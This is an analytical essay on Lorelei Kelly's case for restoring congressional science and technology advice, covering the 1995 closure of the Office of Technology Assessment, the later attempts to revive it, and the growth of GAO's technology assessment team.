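# Lorelei Kelly's case for rebuilding science and technology advice in Congress

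## What Congress lost in 1995 and what Kelly concluded from it

Lorelei Kelly is an American researcher and former congressional staffer who studies how the United States Congress gets and uses expert knowledge. She argues that Congress dismantled its shared expertise in 1995 and should rebuild it in a modern form. She came to Washington in the late 1990s at the urging of Representative Elizabeth Furse. According to Hawkinson's *Lorelei Kelly's Lifelong Fight for a Modern Democracy*, Furse told her that Speaker Newt Gingrich had eliminated the informal arrangements members used to help each other on issues. Kelly (2026) outlines her career since then in a biography for the House Appropriations Committee. She founded Security for a New Century, a bipartisan study group on global security for both chambers, and directed it from 1998 to 2006. She ran the Smart Congress program at New America,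 a Washington think tank, from 2012 to 2015, and then led Georgetown University's work on modernizing Congress for a decade. She is now a principal at Public Good Group, which helps communities design civic projects meant to influence policy.

Few members of Congress have scientific training, yet they vote on weapons, drugs, energy and the internet. They get help from committee staff and from agencies that work only for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and committees, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills will cost. A fourth agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), existed until 1995. A technology assessment is a study of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. Its purpose is to inform legislators while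 leaving the decision to them.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress set up OTA in 1972 largely because it did not want to depend on the executive branch for technical advice. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces the idea to the early 1960s, when members complained that the scientists who testified for a program were often the ones who would spend the money. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

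According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, the law let a committee chair request a study on the chair's own behalf or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board, but individual members of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director as a nonvoting member.

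A chart by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows the steps in a study. OTA staff first talked with the committee, which then made a formal request. Staff wrote a proposal and the director took it to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. The project team then picked an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, collected data, commissioned papers from contractors, and held workshops and site visits. Reviewers inside and outside the agency criticized the staff's draft, and the revised version went to the director and then to the board before release. OTA did not ask the panel to agree, and explained in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* that it sought a wide range of views and kept responsibility for the conclusions itself. Nearly 5,000 outside panelists and workshop participants took part each year.

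Each report took 18 to 24 months, according to Kelly's main work on the subject, *Congress' Wicked Problem* (2012). It laid out trade-offs but made no recommendation. Nancy Lubin, a former OTA project director, told Kelly that her job was "not to resolve the debate, but to inform and enhance it." Lubin also remembered that OTA could write a report only if both a Democrat and a Republican had asked for it. The statute actually allowed a chair to ask alone, and the bipartisan check came from the board. Kelly emphasizes what staff did between the big reports, when they testified and explained technical material in person to people who had to vote on it.

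Kelly puts the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) at about 200, but the statutory cap from fiscal year 1985 onward was 143. Shortly before it closed, OTA explained that it had a permanent core of 143 and brought in temporary staff for particular studies, which took the total above 200. Budget documents show a jump to 193 in fiscal year 1992 and 210 the year after, and the Congressional Research Service suspects that OTA had begun to include contractors in the count. The budget peaked in cash terms at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, about $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. Over two decades the agency produced roughly 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

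### The case for closing it

Republicans took control of the House in January 1995 for the first time in forty years, having promised to shrink government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that funds Congress, said he had found "serious duplication" between OTA and its sister agencies. He argued that CRS had a science division, GAO had scientific staff, and the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the rest. He conceded in the same debate that OTA had done a good job. Kunkle points out that some members had already complained of duplication when OTA was only a bill.

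Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, and that CRS was busy with members' requests. In 2006, Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, added that the National Academies bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do, whereas many members want a trustworthy account of their options so that they can choose for themselves. The charge that OTA duplicated other bodies' work seems weak because, although they covered the same subjects, none had OTA's combination of a congressional board, a panel free to disagree and a report without a recommendation.

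The evidence supported the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' topics, but not that it duplicated their methods. The complaint that OTA was too slow was harder to answer. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders replied that staff also provided briefings, testimony and short papers while they worked on a full report.

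Complaints about OTA's cost went back at least to a 1979 hearing, where senators raised contract overruns and the agency blamed changes in the scope of the work. The accusation of bias did more lasting damage. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but charged that one of its divisions had set out to discredit President Reagan's missile defense plan. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director had commended the division's study. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later said that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. But Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's existence, so Republicans had some reason to wonder whether the agency was trying to please Democrats.

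Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have moved most of OTA's money and analysts to CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm CRS, and OTA closed in September 1995 without merging. Congress never repealed the law that created the agency, so later attempts to revive it have been fights over funding.

### Kelly's diagnosis

Kelly brought the subject to a general audience in her 2011 HuffPost article *Dumb by Design*, while Gingrich was rising in the Republican presidential polls. She called the events of 1995 a lobotomy. Two years earlier, Holt had used the same metaphor for OTA's closure, as Mirsky reported in *Fix Congress's SciTech "Lobotomy"*. Others made similar complaints in 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (2012) collects several, including Bruce Bartlett's charge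 that Gingrich dismantled expert bodies because their staff stood in the way of his schemes.

The article blames a single measure, House Resolution 6, the package of House rules from January 1995, but it is wrong about OTA. The resolution abolished legislative service organizations, groups of House members who pooled office money to hire shared expert staff. OTA served both chambers under its own statute and lost its funding later, through an appropriations act. Government Executive's *Defunct Agency Still Missed* noted at the time that Congress had defunded the agency and "not technically" abolished it. The House can bring back the service organizations by changing its own rules, but funding OTA also requires the Senate and the president.

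The 2012 report treats this point more carefully and in much more detail. Kelly starts by distinguishing information from knowledge. Congressional offices had more information than they could handle. In 2009 they received between 500 and over 1,000 percent more mail than at the start of the decade, and young staffers used search engines and Wikipedia to get a basic grasp of an issue. While a bill was still taking shape, offices lacked context, such as the history of an issue and a forecast of effects, and expert judgment from credible sources. A member deciding whether to back a bill needs to know where its language came from, what the best estimates of its impact are, who will lose by it, whether the Senate is working on something similar, and how constituents will react.

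Kelly calls the result knowledge asymmetry, meaning that trusted expertise is spread unevenly inside Congress. Committees get most of the expert help, members' personal staff get less, and staff in the home district, who deal with constituents every day, get the least. She therefore sees the problem as partly one of distribution, and supplying committees with good new reports would leave much of it unsolved.

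This is why she treats OTA and the legislative service organizations as parts of one system. Her best example of a legislative service organization is the Democratic Study Group, which liberal Democrats founded in the 1950s to get around the conservative southern chairmen who controlled the House. It grew into a research shop of about 20 people, paid from members' office budgets. Before a major vote it sent out fact sheets that gave the bill's background, the amendments to expect, and the arguments on each side. Democrats ran it, but anyone who paid dues got the service, including more than 50 Republicans at its peak. Kelly cites the political scientist Susan Hammond's figure that 66 percent of all legislative staff relied on its information in 1977. The Study Group could explain what was at stake in a vote only days away, while OTA needed a year or two to explain a technology in depth.

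Congress lost both in 1995. Kelly argues that party leaders filled part of the gap with talking points from their own communications offices, and that lobbyists and advocacy groups filled much of the rest. She regards lobbying as a normal part of deliberation and does not want to ban it, but she worries that nobody inside Congress had the standing to check what lobbyists said. She blames both parties, because Republicans made the cuts and Democrats did not reverse them when they later held the majority.

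Her main example is the defeat of two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act in the House and the Protect Intellectual Property Act in the Senate. Their sponsors withdrew them in January 2012 after millions of internet users protested. Kelly asks how Congress came to write language that served such narrow interests, with no technologists present when it was drafted. She leaves aside whether the bills deserved to fail. Her question is a good one, but the example supports her case less than she suggests. Technologists were easy to find in 2012, and she does not show that the drafters looked for advice and found none. A drafter who prefers to hear from one industry can ignore an in-house expert too.

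### How far the evidence goes

Kelly based the report on dozens of interviews with current and former members and staff, many of them veterans of the organizations whose loss she describes. She says the report is not exhaustive and does not cover the allegations of waste and conflict of interest against the service organizations. The interviews are good evidence of how the old system worked but weaker evidence of what its removal caused, because other things changed at the same time and she makes no comparison that would separate their effects.

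Some of her own sources point to those other things. Bill Goold, who worked in the House for 30 years, dated the shift of power from ordinary members to party leaders to the mid-1970s, two decades before the cuts. Stan Sloan, formerly of CRS, told her that polarization had made members less interested in hearing an objective view. She lists the delay of a nuclear arms treaty in 2010 among the failures she attributes to the knowledge gap, but by her own description the treaty was a hostage in a fight over taxes and unemployment, which more expertise on warheads is unlikely to have settled.

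The Republican Study Committee, a conservative group, survived the 1995 rules. Its leaders found another way to pool money, built up a staff of about a dozen, and drew on the Heritage Foundation for research. House members could still share expertise if they wanted it enough, but sharing it across party lines became rare. Polarization could explain that at least as well as lost capacity.

A 2014 Washington Monthly article that took up Kelly's phrase "self-lobotomy" shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In 1995 the new House majority cut committee professional staff by a third. Gingrich also took over the choice of committee chairs, limited their terms to six years, and increasingly had leadership offices write major bills. The number of hearings then fell by nearly half in the House and by a quarter in the Senate, which had made smaller staff cuts and left its committees largely alone.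 Both chambers lost OTA, so its loss cannot explain why hearings fell further in the House. But the staff cuts, the end of the service organizations and the Speaker's new powers all affected the House at the same time, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

A later survey shows that congressional staff shared Kelly's sense of a shortage. In 2016 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan group that works to improve how Congress operates, asked 184 senior staffers in both chambers how important various things were to how their chamber worked, and how satisfied they were with its performance on each. Kathy Goldschmidt, the survey's primary author, and Kelly presented the results in an article for Good Authority.

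| What the staffers rated | Very important | Very satisfied | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have adequate knowledge and skills | 83% | 15% | 68 |
| Members have time and resources to understand and deliberate | 67% | 6% | 61 |
| Access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise inside Congress | 81% | 24% | 57 |
| Adequate technology | 60% | 6% | 54 |
| Adequate overall capacity and support | 62% | 11% | 51 |
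| Adequate human resources support for staff | 49% | 5% | 44 |

The third row is the most relevant to OTA. Its gap is wide, but it also has the largest share of staffers who were very satisfied. The two larger gaps are in the skills of members' and committees' own staff and the time members have to think, and an outside agency could help only a little with either. The method also calls for some caution, because the article gives no response rate, the gap counts only the strongest answer to each question, and a single survey from 2016 cannot show whether staff were any more satisfied in 1994.

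Other scholars doubt that missing expertise is the main problem. Patashnik and Peck (2014), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis?*, argue that critics hold Congress to "unrealistic performance standards" taken from an apolitical ideal that executive agencies do not meet either. They say policy analysis includes defining problems, weighing trade-offs and persuading the public, and a representative body may be good at some of these and bad at others. In 2013 they surveyed 449 policy analysts in the Washington area, and 162 responded. Only 6 percent called lack of information an extremely important reason for Congress's failures to solve problems, while 71 percent said this of partisan polarization, 55 percent of lawmakers' focus on re-election, and 48 percent of pressure from interest groups.

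Kelly could accept the 6 percent, since she too says that Congress has plenty of information. Another of Patashnik and Peck's questions is more awkward for her. They asked respondents to imagine a study in a prestigious journal showing that a federal transportation program wasted money. Nearly half, 46 percent, were at least somewhat confident that the responsible committee chairs would hear of the study, but only 4 percent were as confident that Congress would make a serious attempt to replace the program. These are the guesses of analysts, three quarters of them left of center and few of them employed by Congress, but they suggest that the obstacle comes after Congress has the information.

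The charge of unrealistic standards only partly fits Kelly, because she admired the Democratic Study Group, a thoroughly political outfit that told members what they needed to know to win a vote. Still, Patashnik and Peck conclude that Congress needs different norms, such as fewer sprawling bills on unrelated subjects, more than it needs further analytic capacity. They also cite earlier studies in which policy reports had little independent effect on what legislators do. To answer that, Kelly would need cases in which OTA's work changed a decision in Congress, but the testimonial she prints in her report is a 1987 letter from a US Army general praising an OTA study as a primer for newly assigned officers.

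## Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Kelly gave OTA a single line in the recommendations of her 2012 report, writing that Congress "could consider creating an OTA for the 21st century." In a note, she named Representative Rush Holt as the idea's champion and cited a bill he had introduced nine years earlier. She did not say how big the new office should be, who could ask it for help or how quickly it should answer.

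Elsewhere in the report, Kelly thought Congress needed a "unifying and equalizing" system to correct its knowledge asymmetry. She also found the surviving support agencies too formal and too slow to help while policy was taking shape. An office that met her standard would have to serve every member and their staff, and do so quickly. The old OTA fell short on both counts, since ordinary members could not request a study and a full one took up to two years.

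### Why the 1972 law has not been enough

The law that set up OTA still stands, so the Congressional Research Service (CRS) thinks an appropriation alone may be enough to restart it. But because the 1995 act referred to OTA's "abolition" and disposed of its property, CRS suggests that Congress might also state explicitly that it intends to revive the office. Congress would then appoint a new governing board, the board would pick a director, and the director would have to find offices and hire the rest of the staff. There is a precedent in the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that advises on federal administrative procedure, which Congress also stopped funding in 1995 and restarted in 2009 with $1.5 million.

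Even small sums are hard to find, because OTA's money would come from the bill that funds Congress. Kelly signed a letter about that bill for fiscal year 2020, POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Congress to Increase Funding for the Legislative Branch*. The signers pointed out that the legislative branch received less than 0.36 percent of the roughly $1.33 trillion available to appropriators, and that the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings, wanted another $98 million. They asked for more science and technology expertise but did not mention OTA. The OTA amendments from 2011 onward would have taken the money from the Architect or from a fund for historic buildings, so OTA was competing with repairs for funding.

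### The attempts from 2001 to 2018

| Year | Proposal | Money for OTA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Holt's bill, 87 cosponsors | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2003 | Holt's bill, 65 cosponsors | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Senator Chuck Hagel's energy bill | $25 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2011 | Holt's amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
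| 2014 | Holt's amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2016 | Representative Mark Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2017 | Takano's amendment | $2.5 million | House rejected it |
| 2018 | Takano's amendment | Part of the Architect's budget | House rejected it |

Holt's first bills would have rebuilt something close to the old agency. The later amendments would have provided $2.5 million, less than an eighth of OTA's last budget, but the House still rejected them. Tudor and Warner, two Harvard researchers, observe in their 2019 policy brief *The Congressional Futures Office* that the votes fell almost entirely along party lines.

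In 2007, when Democrats controlled the Senate, its Appropriations Committee decided against a separate office because of budget constraints and instead recommended money for technology assessments at GAO. This supports Kelly's complaint that Democrats did not repair the damage when they had the majority.

The 2018 campaign was different because it came partly from the right. In January the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Bring in the Nerds*, which addressed the usual conservative objections: the cost, the embarrassment of reversing the 1995 decision, OTA's supposed bias, and the fear that another body of government experts would encourage more government intervention. In April R Street's Graves (2018) told House appropriators that they could revive the agency simply by funding a pilot. He thought Congress should first work out what a successful office would look like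 after nearly 25 years, so he did not yet ask them to fund one.

In May 2018, the R Street Institute and three other groups sent congressional leaders a letter titled *Enhancing Congressional Capacity on Technology Policy*. Only organizations signed it, so Kelly's name does not appear. The signers cited the recent hearings with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as proof that lawmakers were not getting expert advice, and proposed using either OTA or GAO to provide it.

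They also described cases where OTA's work may have changed a decision, which Kelly's report did not. They credited OTA with helping to modernize the Social Security Administration's computers, which saved $368 million, and with criticism of the federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation that "contributed to" billions in savings. By 2025, OTA's supporters in the House claimed that its studies had led to the corporation's repeal and saved tens of billions. The earlier wording is safer because neither group separated OTA's influence from the other things that turned Congress against the corporation.

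In the conference report for fiscal year 2019, Congress responded by ordering an outside review of its science advice and encouraging GAO to create a more prominent technology office, but it provided no funding for OTA.

### The Future Congress coalition and the $6 million

The campaign grew into Future Congress, a coalition of more than 40 organizations. Kelly's language reached the coalition indirectly, through a Washington Monthly article that used her lobotomy metaphor and is included in the coalition's reading list, *Key Readings and Other Resources*.

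*Strengthening Legislative Branch Capacity on Science and Technology* (2019), a letter from Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, asked Senate appropriators on May 9, 2019, to fund OTA. Forty organizations signed it, including FreedomWorks and the Log Cabin Republicans on the right and the American Civil Liberties Union on the left. Kelly was one of 52 individuals who also signed, and her signature is the clearest evidence that she backed restoring the agency itself. Nothing in the letter suggests that she helped write it, and it lists Zach Graves, by then at Lincoln Network, and Daniel Schuman of Demand Progress as contacts.

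The same day, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $6 million to restart OTA, Behrens (2019) reported in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*. Takano and Representative Bill Foster had asked for the money in a letter that mentioned driverless cars and face recognition, according to ASME's *House Moves to Re-establish Office of Technology Assessment After 24 Year Hiatus*. The committee expected the new office to complement GAO's work.

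The OTA funding seems not to have advanced beyond the committee. CRS calls the bill, H.R. 2779, "House-passed" in one place, but its history of the bill lists only the committee's approval. The final act, which became law on December 20, included no money for OTA.

In *Modernizing Congress*, published in June, Kelly (2019) had counted this as progress too soon. According to a garbled note in the report, which links to the coalition's letter, OTA "was funded in the 2020 appropriations bill", but this was true only of the House bill.

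The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a bipartisan House committee created in 2019 to recommend reforms, also favored "reestablishing and restructuring an improved Office of Technology Assessment." In March 2020, the House passed a package of the committee's recommendations that did not include this one.

In May 2025 Takano and 33 other representatives, all Democrats, asked for $6 million again. Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee, now under Republican control, approved a 49 percent cut to GAO. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, said he wanted to curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives." A committee that saw GAO this way was unlikely to pay for a second source of technical advice. Supporters were still campaigning in April 2026, when the Center for Study of Responsive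 Law posted another call on its *OTA* page to bring the office back.

### Three ways to redesign the office

The most concrete redesign is a bill that Takano introduced in September 2019 with Foster's support. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a nearly identical one in the Senate with Mazie Hirono, a Democrat. The bills would have renamed OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and let any member request a study, and the office would have chosen among requests by set criteria. Its staff could have briefed members, talked with them informally and given technical help on bills without waiting for the board's approval. Party leaders in each chamber would have appointed the board's members jointly. Both bills went to committee and were still there in April 2020.

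Tudor and Warner would start afresh rather than revive OTA as it was. Much like Kelly, they argue that Congress has plenty of technical information but lacks "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. Members and staff used CRS reports and other research products more than 658,300 times in 2017, but the House and Senate science committees had lost 42 percent of their staff between 1985 and 2015. Reviving the old OTA would mostly give Congress more long reports. In the early 1990s a typical assessment cost $500,000 in direct expenses, and about a quarter of the studies went to committees whose chairs sat on OTA's board.

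The proposed Congressional Futures Office would have a broad charge to improve how Congress collects, processes and uses scientific knowledge, with no fixed product. Its staff would work inside Congress and start with the immediate needs of members and their aides, such as a rapid technical analysis of a draft bill. They could also experiment with other services, and would serve members and staff broadly.

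In *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Graves and Schuman (2020) propose keeping more of the old model. GAO's technology team would take on most of OTA's former mission, with a focus on federal programs and spending. Congress would also create a smaller Technology Assessment Service to look ahead at emerging technologies. They want this office to work faster than OTA, be more accessible to rank-and-file members, and have a stronger director. It would also consider ethics, borrow methods of public participation from foreign assessment offices, and pay more attention to economics and market-oriented approaches.

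### Access, speed and survival

Tudor and Warner's Futures Office comes closest to Kelly's demand for expertise open to all, because it treats staff as clients along with members and puts quick help first. Graves and Schuman would give ordinary members access, but their office would still focus mainly on studies of technologies. Takano's bill falls between the two, with formal access for every member and a good deal of informal help.

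None of these designs can guarantee an answer to every request. OTA received many more requests than it could accept, even though ordinary members could not submit them. A budget of $6 million would pay for twelve full assessments a year at the old price of $500,000 each, and Congress has 541 members, including nonvoting delegates. An office on that budget could serve all of them only by spending most of its time on short answers. This is a strong practical argument for the Futures Office, or at least for the quick services in Takano's bill.

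Wide access might also protect the office politically. Graves and Schuman explain that OTA was vulnerable in 1995 because it received less than one percent of the legislative branch budget and its main supporters were committees whose own budgets were under threat. A witness from the Heritage Foundation told appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work" but still wanted it abolished. Members who had used the office themselves would have had more reason to defend it.

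Partisan capture is harder to guard against. Tudor and Warner think OTA's name carries too much "political baggage" from 1995, which a new institution would avoid. But Congress would have to agree on a new institution's mandate and structure, while OTA needs only money. The stronger director Graves and Schuman propose could keep board members from steering the work toward their own committees. But the board gave OTA supporters in both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who sat on it, defended OTA in 1995 as "one of the few truly neutral sources of information for the Congress." Takano's proposed joint appointments would keep that advantage and give each party a say over the other's choices, though they could also cause deadlock.

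Rules about appointments cannot create support for OTA where it is missing. Michael McCord spoke for the outside review panel, which had not recommended reviving OTA, at a December 2019 hearing published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2019). According to CRS, McCord said it would be wrong to conclude that the panel thought reviving OTA was a terrible idea, but he doubted there was enough support to sustain it after Congress had chosen not to revive it for 25 years. Later events support his doubt. A Republican senator had introduced a bill to revive the agency in 2019, but no Republican signed the 2025 request.

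The charge of duplication has also become more serious than in 1995, because GAO now makes technology assessments. The Lincoln Network and Demand Progress letter responds that OTA would be better at foresight and emerging technologies, and GAO at oversight of federal programs. But GAO also studies emerging technologies. In December 2019 it published an assessment of machine learning in drug development, the kind of subject the signers wanted to give to OTA. A new office that mainly wrote reports would overlap a good deal with GAO. One that mainly answered members' questions would overlap less with GAO and more with CRS, so its value would depend on bringing in outside experts whom CRS analysts do not usually consult.

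On balance, the Futures Office fits Kelly's diagnosis best, though Takano's bill would have provided much of the same access through an agency that already exists in law. The $6 million appropriation Kelly endorsed in 2019 fits least well because, without a change to the statute, it would have restored the old limits on who could request a study and done little for district staff.

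## Building up the technology team at the Government Accountability Office

While the campaigns to revive OTA were failing, Congress was slowly building a substitute inside GAO. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Lincoln Testifies on Modernizing Congressional Oversight and S&T Resources* dates this effort to 2001, when Congress ordered a pilot program of technology assessments at GAO. The program became permanent in 2008. The foundation, which was called Lincoln Network when it campaigned for OTA, saw GAO as the closest match for OTA's mission among the support agencies. Both agencies produced long studies that drew on several disciplines, and worked mainly for committees. In the late 1960s, Congress considered putting the future OTA inside GAO.

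GAO published its first technology assessment, on biometrics for border security, in November 2002. The program stayed small for years. *Science and Technology* (Persons, 2019), the testimony of GAO's chief scientist, lists about 16 full assessments up to the end of 2018. That is roughly one a year, with none between January 2006 and July 2010.

In January 2019 GAO followed the appropriators' advice and gave this work its own office, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). It became the agency's 15th "mission team", with the same standing as the teams that audit defense or health care (Foundation for American Innovation, *What to expect from GAO's new science and tech team*, 2019). STAA produces technology assessments, audits federal science programs, writes guides to managing complex projects and runs a data science lab.

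### The 2019 review and the House hearing

Appropriators directed CRS to commission the outside review, and CRS chose the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management. The academy's panel reported in the fall of 2019. It looked at six kinds of help: quick answers, consultation, short and medium-length reports, technology assessments, introductions to outside experts, and horizon scanning, or watching for developments that may matter years from now. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the panel found gaps in four of them, including consultation and introductions to experts. Those two services help people who are in the middle of writing a bill, so the findings were closer to Kelly's diagnosis than a shortage of reports alone would have been.

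The panel considered whether Congress should strengthen GAO and CRS, create a new agency, or strengthen the existing agencies and add an advisory office. The panel chose the last option and suggested that GAO develop STAA further.

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology took up the question in December 2019, at the hearing where Michael McCord doubted that a revived OTA could keep its support. According to the transcript, Chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson asked whether Congress should bring back a modernized OTA or give GAO more mandates and money. She thought GAO was "still far from filling the gap." Frank Lucas, the senior Republican, had been in Congress when OTA lost its funding, and warned against looking back through "rose-colored glasses." But he agreed that the committee's own experts could not support every member of the House. Johnson said the committee no longer had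 legislative jurisdiction over the subject, so it could discuss the choice but had no bill of its own to advance.

### Staff and output

Published figures for STAA's size vary because some are counts, some are forecasts and one is a goal. Most of them come from GAO (2022) and its 2025 update.

| Date | Staff | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | 49 | Count |
| November 2019 | About 70 | Half of the planned 140 |
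| 2021 | 116 | Count |
| July 2022 | 129 | Count |
| September 2022 | 149 | Forecast |
| 2023 | 165 | Forecast |
| 2025 | 175 | Projection |

Persons called 140 an aspiration that depended on appropriations. The 59 people he mentioned in November 2019 were only the staff with master's degrees or doctorates. GAO's 2025 figure of "more than 100" refers to advanced degrees, and some people hold several.

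By July 2022 STAA had issued 12 technology assessments and 34 Science & Tech Spotlights, which are two-page introductions to a technology. By February 2025 it had issued 32 assessments and 53 Spotlights. In April 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), listed 44 assessments since 2019, but that number includes studies still in progress.

STAA's projected staff of 175 would be larger than OTA's permanent core of 143, but only part of the team does the work OTA did. OTA's staff worked on assessments and related papers. STAA issued six assessments in calendar year 2024 and 23 audit reports in fiscal year 2024, and its engineers also help other GAO teams with their audits. GAO's published totals do not show how many STAA staff do each kind of work.

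### From request to report

In 2025 GAO published an assessment of how generative AI may affect people and the environment. Congress can require such a study by law, a committee's chair or senior minority member can request one, or the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can start one independently. Individual members can also request studies, but GAO gives their requests lower priority. GAO's technology team, STAA, often starts assessments itself so that one report can serve several committees. It planned its 2023 study of fusion energy for four committees and eight other members who had expressed interest.

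GAO consults the people who request a study but makes the final decision on its questions, scope and methods. Scope matters for generative AI because measuring a data center's electricity use requires different evidence from judging a chatbot's effects on its users.

The team then looks for outside experts, often through a contract that GAO has had with the National Academies since 2001. It usually holds a moderated meeting of experts from government, universities, industry and nonprofits, and asks them more questions as the work proceeds. GAO staff check the facts in the draft, and the outside experts and relevant federal agencies review it for accuracy.

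The finished report normally offers policy options and leaves the choice to Congress. A study of AI in forecasting storms, floods and wildfires, for instance, offered five, including filling the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. Persons said in 2019 that an assessment took 8 to 16 months, compared with OTA's 18 to 24. Since then STAA has also published shorter assessments, including two on generative AI in a question-and-answer format.

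Much of this would be familiar to a former OTA analyst. The main difference is who controls the agenda. OTA's board of senators and representatives had to approve each study, while STAA's studies don't need approval from such a board. This makes it easier for STAA to start a study, and it lets the minority party's senior committee members request one directly, which OTA's law did not. But it also leaves STAA without a group of members from both parties who have endorsed its choice of subjects.

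GAO's legal access to agency records that the public cannot see gives STAA a clear advantage over a university or a think tank. For an assessment of irrigation, STAA used unpublished Agriculture Department data to model farms' water use and found that efficient equipment alone might not save water.

### Kelly's four criticisms

Kelly has said very little about STAA. In *Modernizing Congress*, she counts it among three recent milestones and writes that Congress "is replenishing part of" its capacity for technology assessment within GAO. She mentions a "lively debate" about STAA in a note but does not take a side, and her recommendations in that report are for members, staff and local institutions. In *Testimony concerning modernization recommendations that build legitimacy for Congress* (2026), she asked House appropriators for $10 million each for the House's modernization account, the Clerk's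 data systems, the House Digital Service and committee staff, but did not mention GAO. She does not seem to have published a plan for STAA, so her 2012 comments on the support agencies are the closest thing to her own standard for judging it.

Kelly then called CRS, GAO and the Congressional Budget Office "tremendous" but inadequate resources. She complained that they had too few experts, were "cloistered, formal and academic", provided information that served "to justify not inform", and were reactive. She was writing about all three agencies together, and most of her details concern CRS, so her complaints are not a careful assessment of GAO. It is still useful to ask whether they apply to STAA.

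The shortage of experts has eased the most. By early 2025 the team's members held 42 doctorates, in fields such as microbiology and aerospace engineering, and GAO says it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology. Demand was low, however, so this record doesn't show that the team could meet a greater need. In 2024 STAA gave more than 90 technical consultations, to over a dozen committees and a little over 20 members or their staff, or about 4 percent of members' offices. Some of the other offices may not have needed the service, while others may not have known about it or may have assumed that GAO worked for committee chairs.

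GAO has also tried to make itself easier for Congress to reach. The chief scientist holds weekly office hours and hosts monthly talks in a House office building, and staff from 14 committees and 50 members' offices came to the first ten events. In 2024 senior officials contacted more than 150 members who were neither the chair nor the senior minority member of a committee or subcommittee. These are sensible responses to one part of the knowledge asymmetry Kelly describes, the gap between committees and personal offices in Washington. They do much less for staff in members' home districts, whom she considers the worst served. GAO has 11 field offices, but Persons valued them for recruiting and for their links with universities and federal agencies, and did not describe them as a service to members' local staff.

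Kelly's third complaint came from congressional staff. She took it to mean that the agencies were too slow, and too reluctant to propose ideas, to help while a policy was taking shape. The best evidence for STAA concerns this complaint. In 2023 and 2024 its experts and their GAO colleagues commented on 17 draft bills, for eight committees and the staff of five members. They advised one committee's staff for six months, sometimes answering within 24 hours, before the committee amended and voted on several AI bills. In July 2024 they took less than a day to respond to a chair's draft AI legislation. OTA's staff could have given a drafter similar help in 1994, and Kelly found this kind of help missing when Congress wrote the online piracy bills.

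It is harder to tell whether the advice changed any of those bills, because the consultations are confidential and GAO counts them without reporting what happened to the text. Audits are easier to measure because agencies either carry out their recommendations or do not. By early 2025, agencies had implemented 94 of the 210 recommendations in STAA's audits. Assessments offer options instead, so they can't be measured this way. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) gives a favorable account, describing STAA as designed to give lawmakers just what they needed when they had to deal with the fragile supply of computer chips. But a committee that had already decided to subsidize chipmakers could also have used a good briefing to justify the decision.

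STAA's record on the fourth complaint, that the agencies only react, is mixed. It can start its own studies, so it doesn't always have to wait for requests. GAO published an assessment of AI in March 2018, well before most members had heard of large language models. In November 2024 it began a series on technologies that may matter later. The first paper covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics, and the second, in April 2026, covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of debris from orbit. But requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, leaving at most 5 percent for work that Congress hasn't requested or required.

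The Spotlights were supposed to help with speed as well as foresight. In 2019 Persons said one took four to six weeks. According to the 2025 report, three months is typical. That is still fast by OTA's standards, but too slow to inform a vote the following week, which was the Democratic Study Group's specialty.

### An audit agency as a home for foresight

Some of OTA's supporters think GAO is the wrong place for this work, no matter how many scientists it hires. Auditors ask whether a federal program did what the law intended, and they need evidence of what has already happened. Foresight requires judgments about technologies that may have little track record and no federal program. An agency whose reputation depends on never being wrong about the facts may be too cautious to make such judgments. Even the statute that Persons cited for self-initiated work uses audit language, authorizing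 GAO to evaluate the "results of a program or activity" of the government.

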